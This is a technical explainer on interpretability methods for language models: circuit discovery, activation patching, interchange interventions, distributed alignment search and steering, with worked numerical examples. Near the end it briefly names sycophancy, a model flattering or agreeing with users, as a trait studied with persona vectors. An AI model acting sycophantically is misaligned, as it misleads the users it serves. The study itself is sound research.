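The usual distance D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose τ is 0.01 and D is already 0.050 after earlier removals. If patching the next edge raises D to 0.053, the method removes the edge because the increase of 0.003 is less than τ. If patching raises D to 0.120, the method keeps the edge because the increase of 0.070 is greater than τ.

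ACDC tests each edge after removing those it has already found unnecessary, so it can detect some redundancy that scoring edges separately would miss. If two edges do the same job, the first may seem unnecessary, but the second becomes essential once the first is removed. However, the order of the tests can determine which edge is kept, and Conmy and colleagues found one task on which the order changed the results.

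One test case for ACDC was the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in the manual circuit.

ACDC was less successful with parts that work against the correct answer. On the indirect object task, it missed the negative name movers with logit difference as its metric, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds. Its results also varied with the choice of metric and counterfactuals. Because each test needs its own run of the model, testing the millions of edges in a large model would take far too long.

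Another approach is to learn which parts to keep. The researcher attaches a number between 0 and 1 to every edge or node and uses gradient descent to push as many of these numbers as possible to 0 while preserving the behaviour. A 2026 version by Haider and colleagues does this at several scales, from whole blocks to single neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, such methods usually find sparser circuits, but the results depend on chance and on training settings such as the learning rate.

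### Scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the thousands of separate tests with one estimate for all edges. It applies the formula of attribution patching to edges:

score(u → v) = (z̃_u − z_u) · ∂F/∂(input to v)

The first factor depends only on u and the second only on v, so attribution patching's three passes are enough to score every edge.

In the earlier example, a head's output changes by (−3, 0) between prompts and its gradient is (0.9, 0.3), which gives an estimated effect of −2.7. If only two later nodes read from the head, with gradients of (0.7, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2) at their inputs, the edges to them score −2.1 and −0.6. These add up to the head's own score and show that most of its estimated effect goes through the first node.

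Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, kept the k edges with the highest absolute value of this score. EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Accurate estimates do not explain this result, since estimated and exact edge effects were only weakly correlated (R² = 0.27) on the third task's small model. They therefore suggest using EAP to discard most of the edges, then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone in their test.

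EAP inherits the saturation problem of attribution patching, and it can't use KL divergence at all. KL divergence is at its minimum when the model runs normally, so every gradient is zero there. Hanna and colleagues addressed both problems with EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients and averages over m steps from the counterfactual input to the original:

score(u → v) = (z̃_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂F/∂(input to v at each step)

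They found that five steps were enough. They then compared circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small using the faithfulness formula, with the score on the counterfactual prompts as the baseline.

EAP-IG improved on EAP most in the tasks where EAP did worst. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered nothing until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the edges EAP chose came from heads with no incoming edges in the circuit, so those heads could carry no information from the original prompt. When the researchers removed such heads and their edges, nothing was left of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges. The task requires the edge from the input to the first MLP, which EAP scored too low and EAP-IG ranked highly.

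Integrated gradients didn't help everywhere. On the indirect object task, circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG using logit difference leveled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with exact patching than EAP's did, but its total error was not consistently lower. Its advantage seems to come from ranking a few indispensable edges correctly.

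These results also suggest that overlap with a known circuit is an unreliable way to judge a method. A circuit can share most of its nodes with the known circuit and still fail because it lacks one crucial edge. Hanna and colleagues found the same problem when they ran circuits on each other's tasks. The circuit for naming the country of a given capital and the circuit for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58, measured as shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit. The category circuit recovered 0.61 of the capital task, but the capital circuit recovered only 0.2 of the category task.

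Published circuits are an imperfect standard for judging discovery methods. Conmy and colleagues expect them to include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. The circuits are also widely known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 explains the indirect object circuit and lists what it calls the "canonical heads" from earlier work, wrongly crediting that work to Anthropic. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore be repeating published results.

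Most of these methods look for one circuit per task and average their scores over many prompts. Wu and Barez adapted EAP-IG in 2026 to find a separate circuit for each prompt. Barez and colleagues consider this useful for ordinary user questions, where the relevant computation can vary greatly between prompts. However, a circuit found for one question may not apply to a similar one.

### Circuits made of features

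A circuit of heads and MLPs leaves much unexplained, because an MLP can do thousands of different things. Marks and colleagues used SAE features as nodes instead. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and rewrote each activation as

x = (sum of active features) + b + ε

where b is a fixed offset and ε is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The error ε, which accounted for 1–15% of the variance, is also a node. Because the features, offset and error add up exactly to the original activation, splitting it this way doesn't change the model's behaviour.

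They then kept the nodes and edges whose estimated effects passed a threshold. Attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients with ten steps.

The clearest example is subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb must match "athlete", not "managers". The circuit has two pathways. In one, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the clause's boundaries help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb.

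This circuit overlaps considerably with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars", and less with the one for simple sentences. Yao and colleagues found a similar division in Pythia-1B, where their circuit worked less well when nothing separated the subject from the verb. The division is more likely to be real because it appeared in two models, and in circuits made of features as well as circuits made of neurons.

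The relative-clause circuit has only 86 nodes, because Marks and colleagues set a high threshold so that they would have a manageable number of features to label. Its pathways are easy to understand, but they account for only about a fifth of the behaviour (a faithfulness of 0.21), even though the test left the first two layers intact.

However, removing a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated correct agreement. The two results are compatible because removing one necessary part can stop a mechanism, even if the circuit leaves out other parts needed to reproduce it. A researcher who reports only the effect of ablation can therefore make a circuit look much more complete than it is.

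When Marks and colleagues also removed the residual stream's error nodes, the model's performance collapsed, so some of what the model needs was in the part that the features didn't explain.

It is also unclear whether a circuit must be built from SAE features to be small. Neurons did far worse in this experiment, but Yao and colleagues' 18 neurons had a large effect under a more lenient test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues more generally that circuits built from neurons can be small.

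### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, introduced by Ameisen and colleagues in 2025, trace features through the model on a single prompt, without a counterfactual. The method first replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. According to Barez and colleagues, it then fixes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt and blocks indirect effects through other features.

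With these parts frozen, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A(s → t) = z_s · Σ (r_t · J w_s), summed over the layers that s writes to before t

where z_s is the source's activation, w_s is the direction it writes at a given layer, r_t is the direction the target reads, and J describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry the vector from one place to the other.

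Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and writes along (1, 0) at one layer. A frozen head carries half of this vector to the last token, where a later feature reads along (0.8, 0.6). The first feature's effect on the later one is 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6. If the first feature also contributes 0.4 by writing at another layer, the edge has a total weight of 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0.

The full graph is far too large to read, so researchers prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, label the remaining features, and group those with similar meanings. Error nodes represent the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder does not reconstruct.

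Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one example, they prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The answer depends on two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

The graph contains both steps. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate a group of features that promote the names of capitals. This group and the "Texas" features feed into features that promote "Austin". A weaker path also runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step recall with a shortcut.

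The researchers tested the graph in the original model by replacing the activity of the "Texas" features with activity for California from another prompt. The model's output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a model relying only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should not have changed its output in this way.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism, and the researchers grouped the features by hand. The graphs also inherit the transcoder's errors, which appear as error nodes but remain unexplained.

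Because attribution graphs freeze attention, they also cannot explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. In the indirect object task, the decisive step is when the S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention towards "Mary". An attribution graph would take that attention as given, so it could show information about "Mary" reaching the output, but not why the model copied from "Mary" instead of "John".

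Some recent work changes the model to make its circuits easier to trace. In 2026, Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a language model so that each head attends to only a few tokens. Its performance stayed close to the original's, and its attribution graphs had fewer components between one feature and the next. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) makes a more drastic change, training models in which most weights are zero. Barez and colleagues report that this produces much smaller circuits but makes training unstable and difficult to scale. A small circuit in such a model also doesn't show how an ordinary model does the same task.

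### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers usually speak of finding "the" circuit for a behaviour, which assumes there is only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough that they could check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

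We can compute XOR in more than one way. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods give the same answer for every input, but their intermediate steps are different.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves and found many that did so without error. They could also match the neurons in any one of these circuits to logic gates in several valid ways.

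The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested the neurons by swapping their activations between inputs and checking whether the effect matched what the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, each at several locations in the network.

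The first result is perhaps not very worrying, because it concerns circuits that reproduce the output, and Wang and colleagues had already explained why reproducing the output isn't enough. Hanna and colleagues expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be relatively unique. The second result is harder to dismiss, because swapping activations tests the intermediate steps as well as the output, and incompatible explanations still passed that test.

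It isn't clear how far this applies to language models. A network with six hidden neurons and four possible inputs offers few ways to tell explanations apart. A language model can be tested on an enormous range of prompts where two explanations might disagree, but it also has vastly more possible circuits, too many to check.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that predicts the model's behaviour or allows people to control it. But someone who wants to know what the model actually computes would need stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that rule out different alternatives.

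## How does intervention test whether a part causes a behaviour?

Two incompatible explanations can predict the same output, but they often predict different results when a researcher changes part of the model. For example, a researcher might test whether head 7 of layer 13 in Pythia-1B carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Whether the result supports this explanation depends on what the researcher replaced the head's output with, in which run, and how the change affected the rest of the model.

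### Patching step by step

Patching applies causal mediation analysis, a framework for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. According to Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, the approach became popular in 2020, when Vig and colleagues used it to score neurons and attention heads. To test the head on "The nurse" and "The nurses", we would:

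1. Run the model on "The nurse", record F, and store the head's output.
2. Run the model on "The nurses" and record F.
3. Run the model on "The nurses" again, replace the head's output with the stored one, let the later layers respond, and record F.
4. Divide the change in F by the natural difference between the two prompts.

The last step gives

normalised effect = (F_patched − F_counterfactual) / (F_original − F_counterfactual)

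Suppose F is +4 on "The nurse", −4 on "The nurses" and −2 in the patched run. The patch moved F by 2, and the difference between the two prompts is 8, so the normalised effect is 0.25. A value of 0 would mean that the patch did not change F, and 1 that it fully restored the preference for "is". The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

In 2023, there was little agreement on how to carry out these steps. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the variants and recommended logit differences such as F over probabilities. On the indirect object task, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the counterfactual run. No patch could lower that average by more than 0.03, so measuring probabilities failed to detect one of the two negative name mover heads.

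Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that logit differences can also make a patch look effective when it has only broken the model. If the broken model no longer prefers either verb, F rises from −4 to 0 and the normalised effect is 0.5, although the patch supplied no information about the noun. They advise checking each answer's logit or log probability separately, because a patch that carries "singular" should both make "is" more likely and make "are" less likely.

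They also suggest patching large parts first, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then patching heads and neurons only where the large patches have an effect.

### Zero, average and counterfactual values

The choice of replacement can greatly change the result. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 after "The nurse" and 5 after "The nurses", and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to F. We replace the neuron's activation in the run on "The nurse", where F is 4.

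| Replacement | New activation | Change in F |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 |
| Average of the two prompts | 5.5 | −0.25 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | −0.5 |

This neuron barely distinguishes the two nouns, but zero ablation makes it look responsible for three quarters of the preference for "is". Substituting the counterfactual value shows that the neuron accounts for only 0.5 of the natural difference of 8. Substituting the average gives half that effect, because the average lies midway between the neuron's two activations.

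Heimersheim and Nanda recommend counterfactual values in most situations because the researcher can choose which property to change. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", a researcher could take activations from "The Louvre is in" to find the parts that handle the landmark, or from an Italian version of the sentence to find the parts that handle the language. Zero ablation would disturb both properties, but it is still reasonable for testing whether the model needs a component for anything.

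Another option is to add random noise to the embeddings of the key words, as Meng and colleagues did in 2022 to locate factual knowledge. When Zhang and Nanda repeated this kind of experiment in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect in the early-to-middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as when they replaced the landmark in the prompt with a related one.

Noise also seems to disrupt the mechanism being studied. On ordinary indirect object prompts, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they gave the two names nearly equal attention, at 0.26 and 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, which normally direct the name movers, the normalised effect was 1.04 if the corrupted prompt contained a real name and 0.49 if it contained noise.

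### Testing one route with path patching

Patching head 7 of layer 13 changes what every later part receives. If F falls by 3, the head might have raised F directly, or only through the later neurons in the agreement circuit. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the indirect object circuit, can separate these routes. We run the model on "The nurse", deliver the head's counterfactual output only to the later neurons, and hold the other components at their original values. We then measure how F changes as the neurons respond to the altered input. To test the direct route, we deliver the counterfactual output only to the final logits in another run.

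If F falls by 2 when we patch the route through the neurons and by 1 when we patch the direct route, the head influences the verb through both. If patching the direct route had no effect, the head would influence the verb only through the neurons. The two effects may not add up to the effect of an ordinary patch, because later layers can respond nonlinearly to the combination.

Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish a part that passes on a signal from one that only adjusts its strength. Ordinary patching can't separate them because changing either kind of part changes what a later part does. They leave path patching until last because there are many more possible paths than parts.

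### Removing a part and installing it

Researchers can patch in two directions. They can remove a part's natural value from the original run (noising) or install that value in the counterfactual run (denoising). Two tiny models show why these are not mirror images.

Suppose two models each have two parts with activations a and b, both 1 in the original run and 0 in the counterfactual run. One model computes F = max(a, b) and the other computes F = min(a, b), so both give F = 1 in the original run and F = 0 in the counterfactual run.

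| Model | Remove a from the original run | Install a in the counterfactual run |
|---|---|---|
| F = max(a, b) | max(0, 1) = 1, so nothing changes | max(1, 0) = 1, so F is fully restored |
| F = min(a, b) | min(0, 1) = 0, so F is lost | min(1, 0) = 0, so nothing changes |

In the max model, a is sufficient but not necessary for the behaviour, while in the min model it is necessary but not sufficient. A researcher who patched in only one direction would dismiss a in one of the models, although a contributes as much as b in both. Researchers therefore need to test necessity and sufficiency separately, as Yao and colleagues did for the agreement circuit.

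The min model also shows that a null result is easy to misread. Installing a alone can leave the output unchanged even though a carries relevant information, because its effect depends on b. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, overlooks this case when it suggests that an unchanged output means the relevant information was somewhere else.

The parts of a real circuit feed into one another, which complicates these tests. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Removing either part's output breaks the behaviour. However, installing the neuron's output in an unrelated prompt produces "Prize" without the head, because that output already reflects what the head copied. Installation can therefore succeed with only one stage of a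 circuit, while removal can also find the stages before and after it.

Each of several parts can also be sufficient on its own. Cirillo and colleagues ran a sound classifier on a recording of rain and replaced some of its activations with those from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Replacing the MLP's output in any one of the first three blocks was enough to change the answer to "vacuum cleaner". This doesn't tell us whether the model needs any particular one of those MLPs.

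Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two directions measure different quantities:

loss from removal = gain from installation + I

I = F_original − F_installed − F_removed + F_counterfactual

The interaction I measures how much the part's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the max model, I is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and in the min model it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The interaction is zero if the rest of the model responds linearly, and it tends to be small if the two prompts produce similar activations.

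Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of installing each head's output and again by the effect of removing it. On subject–verb agreement, which is an easy case here too, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the indirect object task, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual only exchanged names but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15. Installing the output of GPT-2 small's strongest name mover head raised the logit difference by 2.58, but removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads showed the opposite pattern. Installing their outputs did almost nothing, because the counterfactual prompt had no repeated name for the later heads to act on.

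Researchers also can't reliably predict the effect of changing many parts together from the effects of changing each one alone. Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.7. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.4 when the circuit was intact, but pushed the model towards the wrong name when the circuit was ablated.

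### Testing a hypothesis with interchange interventions

So far, we have asked whether a part matters. A more demanding test is whether it carries the particular variable that a hypothesis assigns to it.

Suppose our hypothesis is that the model computes a variable N, the subject's grammatical number, stores it in the residual stream at the last noun after layer 13, and then uses it to choose "is" or "are". We take "The key to the cabinet" as the base prompt and another sentence as the source, and copy the source's activation at that place into the base run. This is an interchange intervention. The copying is the same as in patching, but we also set N in the hypothesis to its value in the source sentence, and check whether the model and the hypothesis give the same verb.

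The choice of source determines which hypotheses the test can tell apart. If the source is "The keys to the cabinets", "are" is predicted both by N, the hypothesis that the activation carries the subject's number, and by a rival hypothesis that it carries the last noun's number. If the source is "The key to the cabinets", N predicts "is" and the rival predicts "are".

If every possible swap matches, the hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the model, meaning a simpler causal account that gives the right answer under intervention as well as on ordinary inputs. Real models rarely pass so strict a test. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy:

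accuracy = swaps on which model and hypothesis agree / all swaps tested

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory and uses this accuracy to measure how closely a hypothesis approximates a model. If two answers are equally common, guessing would score 50%.

An average can hide where a hypothesis fails. If accuracy is 90%, N might fail at random on a tenth of all pairs, or it might fail only on sentences with relative clauses. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) addresses this by looking for groups of inputs within which every swap succeeds. These groups could show that a hypothesis is correct for some kinds of sentence and wrong for others.

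### Distributed alignment search

Under the agreement hypothesis, we assumed that we could swap a whole activation. If the same activation also holds the noun's meaning, we want to swap only the part that carries N, and that part may not line up with individual neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes "p and q". The network rotates the inputs (p, q) by 20 degrees to get two neurons, adds the neurons, and answers "true" if the sum is above 1.8.

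The neuron activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for the source input (1, 1). According to the hypothesis, replacing p in the base with p from the source should change the answer to "true", since both inputs would then be 1. If we assume the first neuron stores p and replace its value with the one from the source, the activations become (0.60, 0.94). Their sum is 1.54 and the answer stays "false", so the hypothesis seems to fail.

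But p lies along the direction r = (0.94, 0.34). The two activations differ by one unit along r, so swapping only the component along r turns the base activation into (−0.34 + 0.94, 0.94 + 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). Its coordinates sum to 1.88, and the answer changes to "true" as predicted.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions by gradient descent. For an activation h with d numbers, it learns a matrix R whose k columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another:

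ĥ = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

The formula replaces the base activation's position along the k learned directions and keeps everything else. Training adjusts R so that the model's answer after the swap matches the answer the hypothesis predicts, without changing the model's weights. The researcher chooses k, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns k as well. The method is still in use, for example in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts.

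Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They hypothesised that the network first checks each pair separately. Distributed alignment search reached 100% accuracy on the swaps, compared with 60% for the best assignment of whole neurons found by brute-force search.

It also reached 100% on a BERT model that judged whether one word's meaning includes another's, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a perfect score on the swaps doesn't establish what form the variable takes. A second search inside the learned subspace split nearly all of the supposed relation into the identities of the two words, so BERT seems to have stored the words side by side and compared them only later. The same check on the network that compared pairs stayed at chance, so that network probably did represent the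 relation itself.

A flexible search can also produce good results that don't reflect anything the model has learned. Geiger and colleagues applied theirs to untrained networks and found that it could raise accuracy above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Running the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the model is a sensible baseline.

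### Prompts that differ in too much

The prompts "The nurse" and "The doctors" differ in occupation as well as number, so an attention head with a large effect might carry information about either. Changing one property at a time avoids this ambiguity, but using pairs of prompts that differ very little can miss parts of the model that are necessary for the behaviour.

On the indirect object task, Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" and detected only one of the three name mover heads. When they changed the earlier names instead, they found all three with nearly every patching variant they tried. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the counterfactual prompt with the induction heads. When the counterfactual prompt contained three unrelated names, one of these heads had the second-largest removal effect in the model. When it only exchanged names, all four induction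 heads fell outside the top 26.

A single counterfactual prompt is therefore not enough. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow changes for exploring what each part responds to, and a wide range of prompts for checking a complete circuit. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), which proposes guidelines for reviewing interpretability studies, lists the choice of counterfactual prompt as a pitfall of patching and recommends using several prompt distributions. For agreement, one set of prompt pairs might change the subject's number, another the second noun's number, and a third the nouns themselves.

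### Activations the model never produces

An intervention can put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, at a distance of 1.41 from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that mixing individual numbers this way eventually produces points outside the natural region, for almost any shape of region. They also measured this divergence in real models for three common kinds of intervention, including distributed alignment search.

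Moving an activation outside the range that natural inputs produce is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a neuron that never fires on real inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden neurons that answers "A" if their total activation is positive. The third neuron is silent on all natural examples of both classes. They then added the average difference between the classes to the activation of a class B example, a common way to turn one class into another. The answer changed to "A" as intended, but the third neuron supplied the entire effect. When they moved the altered activation to the nearest point in the natural range for class A, the answer no longer changed.

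Taking a whole activation from a real run reduces the risk because that activation is natural on its own, but it may still be inconsistent with the rest of the run it is inserted into. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and repeating it in several contexts, because an altered activation can be harmless in one context and change the answer in another. They also tested a training penalty for distributed alignment search that pulls each altered activation towards natural ones with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy.

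An intervention that puts the model in an unnatural state may be acceptable if the goal is only to show that a direction can control the output, as in steering, but not if the goal is to show that the model itself uses that mechanism.

### Later layers that repair the damage

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are an example of a more general pattern: when researchers remove a component, later layers may make up for some of the loss. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect and, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, found that later layers made up for about 70% of a removed component's contribution. If a head normally adds 2.0 to F and later layers replace 1.4 of it, removing the head lowers F by only 0.6, so the head looks much less important than it normally is.

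One remedy is to compare the effect of removing the head with its direct contribution to the logits. If the direct contribution is much larger, we can remove the head again while holding the later components at their original values, so that they can't compensate. Another remedy is to remove the head together with its suspected backups.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of removing heads in the indirect object circuit, with and without the main name movers, and found that the label "backup" covers different behaviours. Head 2 of layer 10 behaves like a true backup, because its removal effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the main name movers were gone. Head 2 of layer 11 normally hurts the task, but it began to help. Three other heads that Wang and colleagues had classed as backups had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they seem to contribute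 even when the name movers are intact. The effect of a negative name mover also changed sign, so some of the apparent repair comes from parts that stop hurting the task.

### Subspace patches that wake dormant pathways

A search for the right subspace can find a direction that changes the output even though the model never uses it. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen, and a two-number example illustrates the idea. Let an activation be (u, v). The first number, u, is +1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural nouns, but later layers ignore it. The second, v, is always 0 on real prompts, but later layers would add 4v to F if it changed. The model gets the noun's grammatical number from elsewhere.

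Suppose the search picks the direction r = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between u and v. We swap the singular activation (1, 0) into the plural activation (−1, 0), but only along r. The two activations differ by 1.41 along r, so the swap adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1). The patch has used the information in u to switch on v, which no real prompt does. F still rises by 4, so r seems to be where the model stores number even though it isn't.

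Swapping the whole activation instead gives (1, 0), where v is still 0, and F doesn't change. When a subspace has a much larger effect than the whole activation that contains it, researchers should suspect a dormant pathway.

Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed later layers into unusual states. The researchers could then switch the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them.

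Distributed alignment search often found the planted pathways. When a model had to choose "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect from the kinds of pathway that drove neurons outside their normal range. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. High interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a natural mechanism if the search can use an easier route.

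Measuring how far an activation was from natural ones did not help identify false successes. On the pronoun task, swaps that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen got better results by testing later neurons. They held each one within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. This separated genuine successes from false ones well, except when the planted pathway used an unusual combination of neurons that were each within their normal range.

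In unmodified models, they found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that they barred from using the direction it would normally have chosen or the strongest directions of natural variation. About 30% of its successes on agreement looked suspicious. These results are only partly reassuring, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range.

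Liu and Chen also tried penalizing unusual activity in later layers during the search for a direction. In GPT-2 small, the penalty cut the share of successful pronoun swaps that relied on a planted pathway from nearly all to under 5%, but it also modestly lowered the overall success rate. When they prevented the search from using the genuine direction, the penalty reduced the number of false successes but did not eliminate them. For pathways that drove neurons outside their normal range, at least 92% of the remaining successes were still false.

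### Changed routing in mixture-of-experts models

Many recent large models replace the single MLP in a layer with a set of MLPs, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. A patch before the router can change which experts run. Its effect then combines the new information that reaches the experts with the switch in experts. The switch is abrupt, so gradient approximations can miss it.

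We can separate them by running the patch twice, once normally and once with the router's choices fixed to those of the unpatched run. If F falls by 3 in the normal patched run and by 1 with the choices fixed, then 2 of the 3 units depend on the change of experts.

Whether to count those 2 units as part of the mechanism depends on which experts the model chooses without patching. If the counterfactual prompt alone causes the same switch, the choice of experts may be one way the model represents the noun's number, and holding it fixed would hide a real effect. If the patched run uses a combination of experts that appears in neither unpatched run, the result is more likely to reflect an unnatural state. Researchers should therefore record the chosen experts in all three runs.

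In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert has no counterfactual output to copy if the router didn't select it on the counterfactual prompt. Ablating an expert by preventing the router from selecting it can understate the expert's importance, because another expert takes its place and may do much of the same work. Setting the expert's output to zero without changing the router's selections prevents this substitution, but has the usual problems of zero ablation.

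## How well does intervention control behaviour?

Researchers can use the same intervention to learn how a model works or to make it behave differently. A developer who wants a more cheerful chatbot needs cheerful, fluent replies to nearly every prompt and no other changes. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model normally uses the direction that makes it cheerful.

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) used steering to study how three small language models represent emotional tone. Patching showed that good news, such as acceptance to a PhD programme, had its largest effect 53–66% of the way through the models, while the effect of bad news peaked at 14–27%. Venkatesh then added a "good news" direction at the layer identified by patching. On neutral prompts, such as one about borrowing a library book, this shifted the models' predictions towards words like "congratulations",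 which suggests that the layer represents emotional tone as a direction. Venkatesh measured only next-word predictions, so the result doesn't show that steering would produce good replies.

### Steering by difference of means

The simplest way to find a steering direction is to collect activations from one layer on two sets of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and subtract the averages:

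v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

While the model writes, we add this vector to its activations at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

The strength α sets the size of the change, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour.

Suppose activations average (5, 3) on cheerful replies and (1, 1) on neutral ones (the numbers are invented). Then v is (4, 2), and with α = 0.5 an activation of (2, 2) becomes (4, 3). Subtracting the averages removes what the two sets have in common but keeps every systematic difference between them. If the cheerful examples are also longer and the second number increases with length, steering will make replies longer as well as more cheerful.

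Researchers generate replies to new prompts at several intervention strengths and score each reply for the target behaviour and for side effects, such as lost fluency or wrong answers. A random vector of the same length as the steering vector is a useful control, because adding a large enough vector in any direction can change the output.

### Fixing an SAE feature

A sparse autoencoder supplies directions without contrasting sets of texts. The researcher picks a feature with a suitable label and holds its value at α on every token. Because the reconstruction x̂ is imperfect, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, store the error and add it back:

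e = x − x̂

x′ = (reconstruction with the feature set to α) + e

In the earlier SAE example, x was (3, 4), the third feature had a value of 4.5 and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstruction was (2.7, 3.6). The error is therefore (0.3, 0.4). If we fix the feature at 10, the decoder returns (6, 8), and adding the error gives (6.3, 8.4).

Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, so the whole procedure amounts to

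x′ = x + (α − z) d

where z is the feature's natural value and d is its decoder direction. This is ordinary steering along d, except that the push is smaller on tokens where the feature is already strong.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a difference-of-means direction for a character trait, which researchers build from a written description of the trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 with traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, applied it to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B:

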